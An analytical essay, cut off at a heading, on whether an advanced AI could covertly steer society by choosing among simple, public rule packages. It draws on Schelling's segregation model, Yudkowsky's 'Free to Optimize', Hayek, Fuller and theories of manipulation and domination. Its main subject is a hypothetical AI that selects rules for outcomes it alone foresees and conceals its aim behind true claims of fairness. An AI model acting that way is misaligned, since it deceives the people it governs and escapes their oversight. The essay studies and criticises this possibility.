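# Whether an AI could covertly steer society through simple, public rules

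## What it means for rules to be readable and their consequences not

A rule can be public, short and easy to follow even though almost nobody living under it foresees its long-run effect on society. In *Free to Optimize*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) suggested that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, might best help people by giving them a world with stable, understandable rules and otherwise leaving them alone. The objection is that the choice and combination of rules could still push society, over decades, towards results that only the AI foresaw, even if every rule were simple and public. No single author seems to have made this whole objection. Its parts appear in separate literatures on voting agendas, defaults (what happens to people who do nothing), designed incentives and the limits of prediction, and most of their writers had human rule-makers in mind.

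### Schelling's model of segregation

The best-known small example is the economist Thomas Schelling's *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), which placed 70 people, 35 stars and 35 zeros, in a row in random order. Each person wants at least half of their eight nearest neighbours, four on either side, to be of their own kind. Anyone who has fewer moves to the nearest spot that meets this demand and squeezes in. The discontented take turns from left to right, and nobody tries to guess what the others will do.

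At the start, 26 of the 70 people are discontented. A star near the left-hand end moves first, passing six neighbours and stopping where two of the four people on each side are stars. Two more stars join it, and then a discontented zero passes four stars in the other direction. Each move changes the count for everybody near the old spot and the new one, so some contented people become discontented and some discontented people no longer need to move. After one round, eight people are newly discontented. After a second, everyone is content, and the row consists of six solid blocks of between 6 and 16 people. Overall, 81.5% of people's neighbours are now of their own kind. Nobody had asked for more than half, and simply alternating stars and zeros would have satisfied all 70.

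The same thing happens in two dimensions. On a board of 208 squares, a third of them empty, Schelling's pieces began with about half their neighbours like themselves and ended with about four-fifths. Of the 138 pieces, the number with no neighbour of the other kind rose from 13 to 54. Computer versions produce similar segregation from milder demands. In NetLogo's *Segregation*, a teaching simulation, agents who each want at least 30% of their neighbours to be like them end up with 70% on average. In another version with the same demand, described in Runestone Academy's textbook chapter *Segregation*, the share of like neighbours rises from 50% at the start to 65% after two steps and 76% after ten.

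How much sorting occurs depends on details that a reader of the rule would hardly notice. Schelling found only slight segregation when people demanded that about a third of their neighbours be similar to them, and a steep rise between 35% and 50%. Rifaki (2026), in *Absence of critical scaling in the Schelling segregation model*, ran more than 12,500 simulations in which unhappy agents move to a random empty square. In these, the change from mixed to sorted happened almost entirely within a band of about five percentage points, with its midpoint near 27.5%. This is partly because, with eight neighbours, two similar ones satisfy a demand of 25%, but any higher demand requires at least three. Raising the demand from 25% to 30% nearly doubles the share of agents who are unhappy at the outset, from 6.2% to 11%. Their moves then make others unhappy, and Rifaki's estimate of the share of agents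 displaced before the population settles triples, from 8.7% to 27.6%.

Boke, Sorochkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience*, compared 54 versions of the rule that differ in such matters as how people search for a new place and what makes a place good enough to move to. Fourteen versions switch once from mixing to segregation, as Schelling's story suggests. Another 20 have a second switch, where people become so demanding that hardly anyone can find a suitable place and the segregated pattern fails to form. Hayes (2013), a science writer who ran the NetLogo version, called this "integration that everyone hates". Ten versions never segregate at any level of demand, and the last ten behave differently depending on how far people look. When people move only to places that satisfy them, segregation sets in at a demand of about 45% if they take the nearest such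 place and about 35% if they search at random. (Boke and colleagues used much larger neighbourhoods than Rifaki did, so their thresholds are not comparable with his.) Such differences probably explain why Schelling saw so little sorting at one-third and NetLogo's users see so much at 30%.

Schelling's model shows that a *legible rule*, one that an ordinary person can read, remember and apply to their own next decision, can have an *illegible consequence*, a long-run effect on a whole society that people could not have predicted from reading the rule. The model does not tell us how real cities came to be divided. Schelling ranked individual choice third in importance, behind organised discrimination and income differences, and Hayes similarly cautions that the model leaves out legal and institutional forces.

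### Four things a person may or may not know

In Schelling's model, residents move according to their own demands about their neighbours, and nobody sets the rule or intends the result. Suppose instead that a town's housing office publishes a rule that any household may transfer if fewer than three in ten of its neighbours resemble it in having, or not having, children, and that the office will offer it a vacant home chosen at random. Someone has now chosen both of the model's ingredients, the threshold for moving and the method of finding a new home.

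A resident of this town may or may not know four separate things. The first is the text of the rule, which hangs on the office door. The second is how the rule affects the resident's own next choice, which takes a minute of counting neighbours to work out. The third is whether, over decades, the rule will divide the town into streets full of children and streets with none. The fourth is why the office chose this rule, with three in ten rather than two, and random offers rather than nearby ones. The office may have copied the numbers from the next town, or it may want to close half the schools and need families to gather near the other half.

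Publishing a rule guarantees that people know its text. They usually also know how it applies to their next choice, though not always if the text is long. Yudkowsky concedes in *Free to Optimize* that modern legal systems do badly at this, since no single person can know all the regulations. Even a short text can be ambiguous. A commenter on the essay blames unreadable tax law for the advantages that legislators hide in it, and offers a tax code about a page long. Another reader asks whether its rates apply to a person's whole income or only to the part within each bracket. If they apply to the whole income, someone whose income rose by a dollar to $40,000 would owe $2,000 more. But adding one sentence to the code would settle that, and for legible rules it is fair to assume that people know what the rule means for them today.

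Reading a rule more carefully does not reveal its long-run effect. Schelling first described his model in print in 1969. According to the review *Emergence* (2025), nobody mapped its range of outcomes until 2009, and the first rigorous proof about the unaltered model came in 2012, for a single level of demand on a one-dimensional ring. *Digital morphogenesis via Schelling segregation* (Barmpalias, Elwes and Lewis-Pye, 2013) extended the proof to almost every level of demand. If the share of like neighbours people demand is below about 35%, hardly anyone moves. Between that point and one-half, very long single-kind blocks form, with lengths that grow exponentially in the size of the neighbourhood. At exactly one-half, the blocks are far shorter. Over part of the range, then, less tolerant people end up less segregated, which few readers of the rule would have guessed. Hayes reports an explanation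 from Robert Kleinberg, one of the computer scientists behind the 2012 proof, that at one-half many small blocks form early and lock into place, leaving the large ones no room to grow.

Schelling found the main surprise by hand, and told readers that they could check it in about ten minutes with a roll of pennies, a roll of nickels and a sheet of paper. People did not need to be mathematicians to discover the consequence, but they did need to try the rule out, not just read it.

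Trying out the rule does not reveal its purpose. Schelling warned that we usually cannot infer people's motives from the pattern they produce together, and the same is true of a housing office's motives. If the office's rule sorts a town, the result looks the same whether the office wanted sorting or copied its numbers. The office could also publish its reasons, but residents would have to take those on trust, which they don't have to do with the rule.

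In an example from *Free to Optimize*, an AI predicts that a man will earn $999,750, wants him to have at least $1 million, and gives him $250. He would have the same amount of money if the AI had given him $250 without predicting his total, so the two cases differ almost only in the AI's purpose. One of the two speakers in the essay's dialogue still says the man wasn't steering his own future in the first case, because the AI had settled the total before he did anything and would have made up any shortfall.

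### The terms

A *rule-setter* is whoever chooses the rules that others live under, such as a landlord who writes the house rules for a block of flats. Below, the rule-setter is usually an advanced AI.

A *rule package* is a complete set of rules adopted together. A town makes only a small change if it bans parking on the high street or makes parking free at the supermarket on the ring road, but if it does both, it may lose its shops. Combinations can also help people in ways that no single rule would suggest. Schelling modelled people who want half their neighbours to be of their own kind, and looked at what happens when one kind is a small minority. He combined a limit on how far people may travel with a rule letting them settle for three like neighbours in eight when four are out of reach. He found that together these rules get everyone the half they wanted, with less travelling than if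 they had been free to go anywhere. The limit steers people into small nearby clusters, which then grow.

An *admissible package* is one that passes every public test people think to apply, such as simplicity, fairness and publicity. Several packages can pass the same tests and still lead to different results. Football leagues, for example, may separate teams that finish level on points by goal difference or by the results of the matches between those teams. Both methods are simple, even-handed and known in advance, but in some seasons they produce different champions. Much of the argument depends on the fact that the tests rule out bad packages but leave more than one admissible package, so someone still has to choose among them.

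*Steering* means choosing an action because of the outcome one predicts from it, so that the outcome tracks the chooser's aims. A parent who puts the biscuits on a high shelf so that the children will eat fruit is steering, but one who does it because the low shelf was full is not, even if the children eat just as much fruit. This definition follows *Free to Optimize*, which describes optimisation as the ability to squeeze the future into the regions one prefers. Steering is hard for outsiders to detect because it depends on how someone arrived at a choice.

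Steering is *covert* when the people being steered don't know its aim or effect, even if they can see the means. For example, every customer can see that a supermarket keeps its milk at the back, but fewer know that a manager may have put it there so that they walk past other products on the way.

The *foresight gap* is the difference between how well the rule-setter and the public can predict what a rule package will do. For example, the rules of roulette are displayed at the table. The casino can closely predict what share of the night's bets it will keep, but many players have never worked it out.

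### Three views and where they part

Supporters of the proposal argue that stable, legible rules leave people free, because anyone can use them for their own purposes and nobody adjusts them to push a particular person around. Critics argue that if a rule-setter foresees what each admissible set of rules will do and picks one for that reason, it is steering society, however plainly it publishes the rules. A third group argues that no designer could predict a society well enough, for long enough, to steer it through rules fixed in advance.

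These views differ on how much rules can change outcomes. In a model where people care about one thing, a few percentage points in a threshold can determine the outcome. Real people also care about rents, schools and relatives, which may outweigh the effect of any rule or amplify it. Schelling did think simple manipulations could shift many people at once, and gave as examples daylight saving time and a round table brought into a conference room where rank matters.

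They also differ on whether knowing a rule protects people from it. The agents that Schelling represents as stars and zeros don't anticipate later moves, and he noted that the results might differ if they did. But he also observed that people acting individually can often change only their own position within the overall result. A family that knows from the proofs exactly how the town will divide must still decide whether to stay as the last household with children on its street. That knowledge might protect families only if they could act on it together, for instance by voting to change the threshold.

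A designer might be able to foresee much more than the public, given the decades between Schelling's rule and the first proofs. But the ten minutes with pennies and nickels suggest that the public could close much of that gap by running the same simulations, at least where the system is simple enough to simulate. A society over several decades may be too complicated for either side.

The remaining disagreement is over whether anyone can check the choice of rules. If neither the text of the rules nor the resulting pattern shows why the rule-setter preferred one admissible package to another, a checker would have to examine the rejected packages, the rule-setter's forecasts at the time, or who else took part in the choice.

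## The case that stable, understandable rules leave people free

Courts usually stand by earlier decisions, even when today's judges know more than their predecessors did. In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky recalls finding this absurd, since no engineer treats a past engineer's design as binding. He changed his mind when he learned the usual justification, which is that people sign contracts and make plans based on what they expect the law to be, and they can't do that if every judge revises the law to improve it. On this account, law exists to give people a predictable environment in which they can improve their own futures, rather than to make the world perfect.

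Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could help people in much the same way. People pray to gods but not to gravity, because they understand that gravity doesn't adapt to individual needs. They learn how it works and use it. An AI could give people better rules that are just as stable, and then stop meddling. A few weeks earlier, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of his positions on AI, he had imagined an AI that sets up better rules, fades into the background and finally vanishes when nobody needs it. He attributed this vision partly to his own individualism and partly to what he called a known principle of psychology, that people are happier when they steer their own lives. But he did not want programmers to build this preference into an AI, because he thought an AI's values should come from what humanity as a whole would endorse on reflection. He offered it only as one human's idea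 of what a good AI ought to do.

The economist Robin Hanson, who was debating AI with Yudkowsky at the time, replied that even so abstract a wish is still the programmer's wish, and that many people would see an attempt to impose it as an act of war. Evidently it was Yudkowsky who answered that someone who divides a pie into equal shares is not on the same moral level as someone who seizes all of it, and that "I choose not to control you" is not a form of control. That seems right about pies, because the person dividing the pie has no say in what the others do with their slices. Whether it also holds for rules depends on how much the person choosing them can foresee.

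Yudkowsky sees two dangers in an AI helping people directly. The help can be so thorough that a person's choices no longer affect whether they get what they want, and it can be so dependable that they stop trying. Rich parents sometimes sap a child's will to work with a trust fund, but they can't predict the child's life closely enough to determine how it turns out, whereas a superintelligence might. Hiding the help would not solve the problem, because people want to steer their own lives and not just believe that they do. By that standard, an AI that covertly steered a society would wrong its members even if they never noticed.

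### The $250 and the $1 million

Yudkowsky objects more to thorough help than to generous help, and he illustrates why with a man who is about to earn $999,750. An AI wants the man to have at least $1 million, so it gives him $250 and leaves. One speaker points out that the man made 99.975% of the money himself. Another asks what would have happened if he had done nothing. The AI would have foreseen that too, and given him the whole million.

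The accountant replies that the AI has already gone, so if the man stopped working now he would have only $250. The objector answers with Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which a reliable predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects you to take that box alone and leave a second one containing $1,000. People who take only the closed box reason that their decision and the prediction go together, so it makes no sense to imagine changing one without the other. Likewise, if the man had been someone who would choose idleness, the AI would have expected idleness and paid for it. Readers who would take both boxes may reject this argument, but they can still ask what policy the AI was following before it made its prediction.

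Suppose the AI gives him $1 million whatever it expects him to earn, and he ends up with $1,999,750. The gift is 4,000 times as large, but the objector says it constrains him less, because every dollar he earns adds a dollar to his total. If the man earns *e* dollars and the AI predicts this correctly, the first policy leaves him with the larger of *e* and $1,000,000. The flat gift leaves him with *e* + $1,000,000. The table gives his total under each of these policies and a third that the essay considers.

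| He earns | AI tops him up to at least $1,000,000 | AI always gives $1,000,000 | AI aims at exactly $1,999,750 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $1,999,750 |
| $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 | $2,500,000 | $1,999,750 |

One commenter on the essay suggests asking only what the AI would have done if the man had worked harder or less hard. Another adds that the difference in outcomes should be proportional to the difference in what he did. Both would compare policies by reading down the columns.

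The last column is a problem for the whole proposal. An AI that wants the man to have exactly $1,999,750, and predicts that he will earn $999,750, gives him $1 million, just as the AI with the flat policy does. The objector agrees that the AI with a target has taken control away from the man, yet "everyone gets $1 million" is about as easy to understand as a rule can be. Whether the same rule leaves people free or determines their futures therefore depends on how the AI chose the amount.

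The accountant finds this "a bit scary", because a well-meaning AI could do the right thing, get the right result, and still wrong someone by the way it decided. The objector accepts this, saying that people care how they come by their own successes even if they don't care who cures cancer. The objector also says that motives show in actions, since an AI that was not aiming at $1 million would be unlikely to have given exactly $250. That inference works for an odd sum given to one man, but a gift of a round million would not reveal the AI's motive.

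Another reader objected that the man's future depends on him even when the AI tops up his fortune, because he can either work for the money or sit idle and receive it. This is true of everything except the size of his fortune, which is the same either way. Similarly, an AI that used rules to fix one fact about a society could leave people free in most other respects.

### Rules made by an alien mind

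One reader of the essay doubted that people would understand an AI's rules. The improvements people want involve everyday ideas that have no simple definition in physics, so the rules might be complicated enough to need intelligence of their own. People could then end up living under an alien mind that was friendly to them for its own reasons. The reader thought it might be better for the AI to seem like a person, because humans have practice predicting people.

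Someone answered that judges also reason in complicated ways, but people can predict them by going through similar reasoning themselves. Maxwell's equations, which govern electricity and magnetism, are much simpler in the abstract but much harder for most people to use. The reader replied that this was the worry, since an alien mind does not reason like a human judge. Another reply objected that humans need to understand only the rules, not the process that produced them, and that an AI that understands humans can require the rules it chooses to be comprehensible to them.

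That is a good answer to the fear of incomprehensible rules. People can play chess without knowing how anyone came up with the knight's move. But an AI that met this requirement would tell people only what its rules are and how those rules affect their next decision. People still wouldn't know why it had chosen them, and the reason behind the choice was the only difference between the two gifts of $1 million.

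### Hayek, Fuller, and Buchanan and Tullock

Another commenter remarked that the economist Friedrich Hayek had already argued for a predictable legal environment. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek compared good laws to signposts, which help travellers reach a destination they have chosen themselves. *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) makes a point similar to Yudkowsky's remark about gravity. If a law threatens the same penalty to anyone who does a certain thing, people can treat it like a natural obstacle and plan around it. A command leaves people less free because it tells a particular person to do what someone else wants done.

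Hayek thought a law was general only if the people who wrote it did not know which individuals it would help or what they would use it for. A rule can fail this test without naming anyone. Germany's customs tariff of 1902 set a special rate for brown or dappled cattle that were reared at least 300 metres above sea level and spent at least a month each summer above 800 metres. Anyone could read the rule, yet it let Germany favour Swiss cattle without mentioning Switzerland. Hayek admitted that even truly general laws could be oppressive, but he thought this unlikely so long as lawmakers had to live under them too.

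In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller uses a king named Rex to show eight ways a ruler can fail to make law at all. Rex decides each case without a general rule. He keeps his code secret, and then judges people by rules he made after they acted. When he publishes a code, nobody can understand it. His later versions contradict themselves, demand the impossible and change from day to day. Finally he produces a good code but ignores it in his judgments. Fuller therefore argues that laws should be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent, possible to obey and reasonably constant, and that officials should follow them.

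Yudkowsky goes further than Fuller. In a comment on his own essay, he proposes a constitutional rule that a person must be able to read the whole law in a month while sleeping eight hours a night. One reader recalls an old custom, perhaps Icelandic, of reciting all the laws aloud before a legislative session. Another, more sceptical reader thinks law can be unambiguous or easy for ordinary people to understand, but not both.

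Rules that meet Fuller's requirements give people a fair chance to plan, whatever the ruler's aims. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that a wicked regime could meet all of them, just as a poisoner can follow principles of good practice. Fuller doubted that such regimes were common, since wicked rulers have usually found it convenient to ignore some laws or keep them secret.

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that self-interested people can agree on rules even when they disagree about most decisions made under them, because people choosing rules for the long term can't tell whom the rules will favour. Card players who would never agree on who should win a hand can agree on the rules before anyone deals. Economists later called this idea the veil of uncertainty.

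Buchanan and Tullock applied the idea to voting. Suppose a club of 100 people must decide how many votes, *K*, are needed to impose a levy. If *K* is 10, small groups can keep charging everyone else, but if *K* is 100, a single member can block any levy. Each member wants the *K* that minimises *E*(*K*) + *D*(*K*). *E* is the member's expected cost from decisions that others impose, which falls as *K* rises. *D* is the cost of reaching agreement, which rises with *K*. Members who don't know whether they will usually be in the majority or the minority expect similar costs at each *K*, so they have reason to agree on the same one. Buchanan and Tullock recognised that this breaks down where lasting divisions of class or religion let people predict which side they will be on.

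A comment on *Free to Optimize* applies similar reasoning to courts. When a likeable but careless driver injures a loathsome man who was doing nothing wrong, a judge may be tempted to let the driver off. A judge whose decision will bind later courts doesn't know who will be driving next time, and so has more reason to look for a good rule and would make the driver pay.

### If the rule-setter can foresee the results

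These arguments all assume a human rule-setter who cannot predict how individual lives will turn out. Some depend on that assumption much more than others.

Hayek's argument depends on lawmakers being unable to foresee a law's particular effects. *The Road to Serfdom* says that once they can, the law is no longer a tool for people to use and becomes a tool that lawmakers use on them. Hayek didn't expect lawmakers to foresee much, because the knowledge a society runs on is scattered among its members. Neither that assumption nor his safeguard against oppressive general laws, which is that lawmakers must live under them too, carries over easily to an AI. An AI that pays no taxes and drives no car doesn't live under its own tax law or speed limits.

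Buchanan and Tullock's voters would still be unable to predict how a rule would affect them, but the AI proposing the rules could. Suppose one tax rule would leave the first of two neighbours with $100,000 and the second with $60,000, another rule would do the reverse, and neither neighbour can tell which rule is which. To both of them, either rule is worth $80,000 on average, so they would accept whichever one the AI proposed. If the AI knows which neighbour each rule favours, it can pick the winner and still get a unanimous vote. The vote shows that the rule was a fair bet given what the neighbours knew, but it doesn't show that the AI was impartial. A judge with the same foresight could also choose precedents that would later favour friends.

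Fuller's requirements still apply almost in full when an AI makes the rules, because a clear, constant and public rule helps people plan however much its maker can foresee. His reassurance about wicked rulers is weaker, because an AI that could get what it wanted through well-chosen public rules would not need secret ones.

Yudkowsky's proposal still has one strong defence, which is that a rule treating everyone alike cannot be tailored to each person. Suppose one person will earn $400,000 and another $600,000. No flat gift can bring both to exactly $1 million. A gift of $500,000 would bring their average to $1 million, but the $200,000 gap would remain, and each would still keep every extra dollar they earned. The AI can choose the average without choosing either person's total. Adding rules weakens this protection. With a 50% tax and a gift of $700,000, for example, the AI could bring the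 two to exactly $900,000 and $1 million, if the tax didn't change how much they worked. But a short set of rules for millions of people has far too few adjustable numbers to determine how each person's life turns out, even if the AI predicts perfectly. It could still determine some averages, such as average wealth or number of children.

The AI could also choose rules without forecasting what would happen to any particular person. The objector in Yudkowsky's dialogue would similarly accept the $250 from an AI that had "predicted the final outcome in less detail". It would be much harder for the AI to avoid forecasting what would happen to society as a whole, because it couldn't otherwise tell whether its rules were an improvement.

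## The case that choosing the rules is a way of steering

Even if an AI can use rules only to decide what happens on average, people care a good deal about averages. A country where most couples have three children differs from one where most have none, even if every couple in both made up its own mind. Someone can therefore accept that stable, legible rules leave individuals with real choices, and still object to how the rule-setter picked the rules. The objection has four premises and a conclusion:

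1. Many rule packages pass every public test.
2. These admissible packages lead to different long-run outcomes.
3. The rule-setter can predict the differences better than the public can.
4. The rule-setter picks a package because of what it predicts.
5. So the outcome tends to follow the rule-setter's aims, even though every rule is public.

The conclusion needs all four premises. If only one package passes the tests, or if all the packages that pass lead to the same outcome, the rule-setter has nothing to decide. If the public can predict as well as the rule-setter, people can foresee a package's outcome and refuse it. If the rule-setter picks a package at random, its aims don't affect the result.

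Later sections test the premises separately. The sections on voting agendas and designed incentives bear on the first two premises, because they cover how many acceptable arrangements exist and how far their results differ. The section on defaults tests the second premise further by examining whether the differences survive once people know about them. The next section challenges the third premise with the case that nobody can predict a society well enough to steer it, and a later one covers how well AI systems forecast. The section on detecting and limiting steering covers the fourth premise.

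### How much the choice could matter

Suppose a rule-setter must settle twenty details of a country's laws, each with two harmless options. For example, schools can fill their places by distance or by lottery, and homeowners can pay property tax every year or when they sell. Nobody minds much which option the rule-setter picks for any one detail, but the twenty choices can be combined in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways.

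Suppose also that the rule-setter cares about one outcome, the share of people who will live in large cities in fifty years. Across the packages this share averages 50%, with a standard deviation *σ* of four percentage points. The rule-setter likes cities, so it forecasts the share for every package and picks the one with the highest forecast. Its forecasts have a correlation of *ρ* with the real results, where 0 would mean guesswork and 1 would mean perfect foresight. If the packages are independent of one another, and forecasts and results both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the rule-setter can expect to beat a randomly chosen package by

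*ρ* · *σ* · *m*(*n*)

Here *n* is the number of packages, and *m*(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best of *n* forecasts will be, on average, *m*(*n*) standard deviations above the typical forecast. But imperfect forecasts overstate how unusual a package is, so its result will be, on average, only *ρ* × *m*(*n*) standard deviations above the typical result. Multiplying by *σ* converts this to percentage points. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured *ρ* or *σ* for a real society.

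| Admissible packages | *m*(*n*) | Gain if *ρ* = 0.1 | Gain if *ρ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.4 | 0.14*σ* (50.6% in cities) | 0.71*σ* (52.8% in cities) |
| 1,048,576 | 4.9 | 0.49*σ* (51.9% in cities) | 2.4*σ* (59.7% in cities) |

Forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 leave three-quarters of the variation between packages unexplained. Even so, a rule-setter using them to choose among a million packages would, over 99% of the time, get more city-dwellers than the average package produces. With a correlation of 0.1, it would do so about 69% of the time, which is better than chance but far from control.

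Better forecasts help the rule-setter more than extra packages do. It gains more from choosing among eight packages when its forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 than from choosing among a million when the correlation is 0.1. For the same reason, stricter public tests may achieve less than people hope. If a new test ruled out 999 of every 1,000 packages, about 1,049 would remain, and *m*(*n*) would fall only from 4.9 to 3.3, so the rule-setter would keep about two-thirds of its gain unless the test happened to remove the packages with the most extreme results.

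Two packages that share nineteen of their twenty answers will usually have similar results, so packages are not independent, and a million of them don't give the rule-setter a million separate chances. Suppose instead that each answer raises or lowers the result by a fixed amount, regardless of the other answers, and that these amounts vary in size like draws from a normal distribution. The best package is then about 3.6 standard deviations above the average, compared with 4.9 if packages were independent, and a rule-setter with a correlation of 0.5 gains 1.8*σ*. If only three of the twenty answers matter, the rule-setter in effect has eight packages to choose from, and the top row of the table is closer to the truth.

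Assuming that packages are independent may also make the rule-setter's task look harder than it is. Under that assumption, knowing what one package does reveals nothing about the next, so the rule-setter would need a million separate forecasts. It would need only twenty if each answer had its own separate effect. It also needs to predict only how the packages compare, not the future as a whole. A war that added three points to the city share under every package would throw off its forecasts of the total but wouldn't change which package comes out highest.

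The formula doesn't give the size of *σ*. If the twenty details barely affect where people live, *σ* might be a tenth of a point, and the gain of 2.4*σ* would be only about a quarter of a point. Anyone who thinks steering through rules is powerful has to show both that harmless-looking rules make a large difference and that an AI could predict that difference.

### Why reading the rules may not help

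Yudkowsky himself later gave a reason to think that people could not catch such a choice by examining the rules. His *AGI ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do most kinds of mental work, would kill everyone if people built it with anything like present methods. In the edition since published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, he writes that people "cannot inspect an AGI's output to determine whether the consequences will be good", because those consequences depend on the real world, which people only partly understand. He adds that an AGI will consider options that people would never think of, and that its most useful plans will rely on facts that it has worked out and people haven't. He thinks an AI whose plans people could fully understand in advance would be much weaker than humans in the field those plans concern.

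His example is an air conditioner. Someone in the thirteenth century could study a correct drawing of one and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the design uses laws of physics that nobody then knew. Someone reading a rule package may be in a similar position, because even when each rule is plain, their combined effect depends on regularities in how people respond to the rules and to each other. The medieval reader could at least switch the machine on and feel the cold air within minutes, while people who adopt a rule package may wait decades for its results and won't see what the rejected packages would have done.

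Yudkowsky was writing about plans and machines powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI, not about school places and property tax. His claim also seems too strong for some rules. Nobody can foresee everything a new law will do, but people can often rule out particular results, and they can test simple rules with coins or a computer. He accepts that a superintelligence might have no advantage over a human in something as simple as noughts and crosses. Judging whether it would have a large advantage in predicting societies requires evidence on the foresight gap.

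Yudkowsky's 2009 proposal in *Free to Optimize* is compatible with this claim, since it requires only that people can use the rules, not that they can check the rules' long-run effects. But there he also takes the AI's good intentions for granted. He calls building an AI that respects people's wish not to be fooled about its help "a mere matter of Friendly AI", his name at the time for AI with reliably humane aims. By 2022 he thought nobody was on course to build such an AI. People don't need to check the rules if the AI is as trustworthy as he assumed in 2009, and his later claim implies that reading them won't reveal the problem if it isn't.

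### Whether it is manipulation

An AI that publishes all twenty rules and keeps quiet about cities is steering covertly, in the sense that people don't know its aim. It is less clear whether the AI is also manipulating them. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The paper was written with online advertising and similar practices in mind. It argues that hidden influence can cost people money, but that the deeper harm is to their autonomy, because it interferes with how they make up their own minds.

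Someone who moves to a city because a published tax rule makes it cheaper knows why they moved, but not that the AI preferred the rule because it would fill the cities. Some philosophers think a hidden intention is enough to make an influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes Radim Belohrad's view that manipulators always present intentions other than their real ones, and Gregory Whitfield's view that they use methods which make their intentions deniable. Public rules suit this kind of manipulator well, because an AI asked why it chose a rule can nearly always say, truthfully, that the rule is simple and fair.

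Alan Strudler, another philosopher the entry discusses, says a person is manipulated if a chain of events has the desired effect only because that person is unaware of it. By that test, the answer depends on whether we consider one person or everyone together. Telling one family about the AI's plan for the cities probably wouldn't change where it lives, because city life would still be cheaper. Telling the whole country before it adopted the package might lead people to reject it, in which case its adoption would depend on their ignorance.

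The entry also distinguishes manipulating people from manipulating their situation. In an example by Joel Rudinow, a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends to a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer believes him and takes him to the hospital. The psychiatrist doesn't believe him, but hospital rules force her to admit him at the officer's request. The man has used the rules to get her to do something she didn't want to do, without deceiving her. A rule-setter who steers a society is much closer to this second kind of influence. Some philosophers, including Claudia Mills, would rather not call it manipulation, since it changes people's circumstances, not their thinking.

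The philosopher Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, rejects the idea that manipulation has to be hidden. He gives the example of a woman who works in online marketing and understands how targeted advertising works. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She has no plans for children and knows what the advertisers are doing, but she begins to have doubts. Klenk thinks the advertisers are manipulating her, and that her awareness of it makes the case more troubling.

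Klenk takes another example from Krstić and Saville. In the Second World War, Japanese propagandists promised good treatment to African American soldiers who deserted. The soldiers knew the promise was false, and the Japanese knew that they knew. But white soldiers could not be sure what their black comrades believed, or what other white soldiers thought they believed. Distrust spread until the Americans withdrew the African American units. Klenk says this happened without deception, though some soldiers arguably ended up with false beliefs about each other. The case shows how a public message can change what a group does even when the people it addresses know it is false.

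Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, it stops being manipulation once the victim spots it, so whether someone is a manipulator depends partly on how alert the victim is. He worries that governments would then prefer to educate the public rather than restrain manipulators. Defenders of the hidden-influence view could reply that manipulation is *attempted* hidden influence, but Klenk points out that Susser and colleagues explicitly reject this. His worry seems justified for rules, because a government could teach every citizen to run Schelling's model without changing what the rule-setter chooses.

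Klenk himself proposes that people manipulate when they want someone to do something and don't care whether their method reveals any reasons that person has to do it. He first called this carelessness, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he calls it indifference, because the earlier word suggested laziness and many manipulators plan with great care. On this account, it matters which behaviour the AI is aiming at. If it wants people to move to cities, a lower tax on city homes does show each person a reason to go. If it wants a country of large cities, the tax doesn't show anyone why that would be a good country to live in, and the AI may not care that it doesn't. Klenk doesn't think manipulation is wrong by definition, and suspects that it is often permissible, as when parents manage small children.

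People can reasonably resent this kind of steering, whatever it is called. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, Massimo Renzo says that manipulators use a person's capacity to reason as a tool for their own ends. A rule-setter who steers through incentives relies on the same capacity, because the plan works only if people respond sensibly to the rules. But Renzo also says that manipulators try to make people respond badly to their reasons, and someone who moves to save tax is not responding badly. Steering through rules therefore has one of the features that make manipulation objectionable but lacks another.

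### Domination

Some philosophers would object to the AI's power to choose the rules even if it never manipulated anyone. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree when someone else has unchecked power to interfere in their choices, whether or not that person uses it. He calls this domination. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes all day, but only because the master lets him. Laws need not dominate people if those people can force the lawmakers to take their interests into account.

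*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applies this to superintelligence. Sparrow starts from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's remark that, if we are lucky, the machines might decide to keep us as pets. He argues that even a pet with a loving owner is not free, because freedom requires a kind of equality that pets and owners don't have. In his view, an AI that can interfere in people's choices without reference to their interests dominates them, however benevolent it is.

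Sparrow's objection needs fewer premises than the one about steering. It doesn't depend on whether packages lead to different outcomes, or whether the AI can predict them. An AI that chose its package by lottery would still dominate people if it could replace the package whenever it liked. That makes the objection harder to answer but less useful for judging the proposal, since it applies equally to an AI that makes rules, one that gives orders and one that does nothing.

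An AI could also steer people without dominating them. Yudkowsky once imagined an AI that sets up better rules and eventually vanishes. Once it has gone, it has no power over anybody, so it is hard to say that it dominates them. Yet if it picked the rules to fill the cities, the cities will go on filling. How far it still controls their future depends on whether people can change the rules. If they can, they are in much the same position as citizens with an old constitution, who may dislike what its drafters intended but can amend it. If they can't, the AI has influenced their future more thoroughly than a master who stays and might change his mind. But rules that people can amend are less stable, and stability was one of the proposal's main attractions.

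### Foreseeing an effect and intending it

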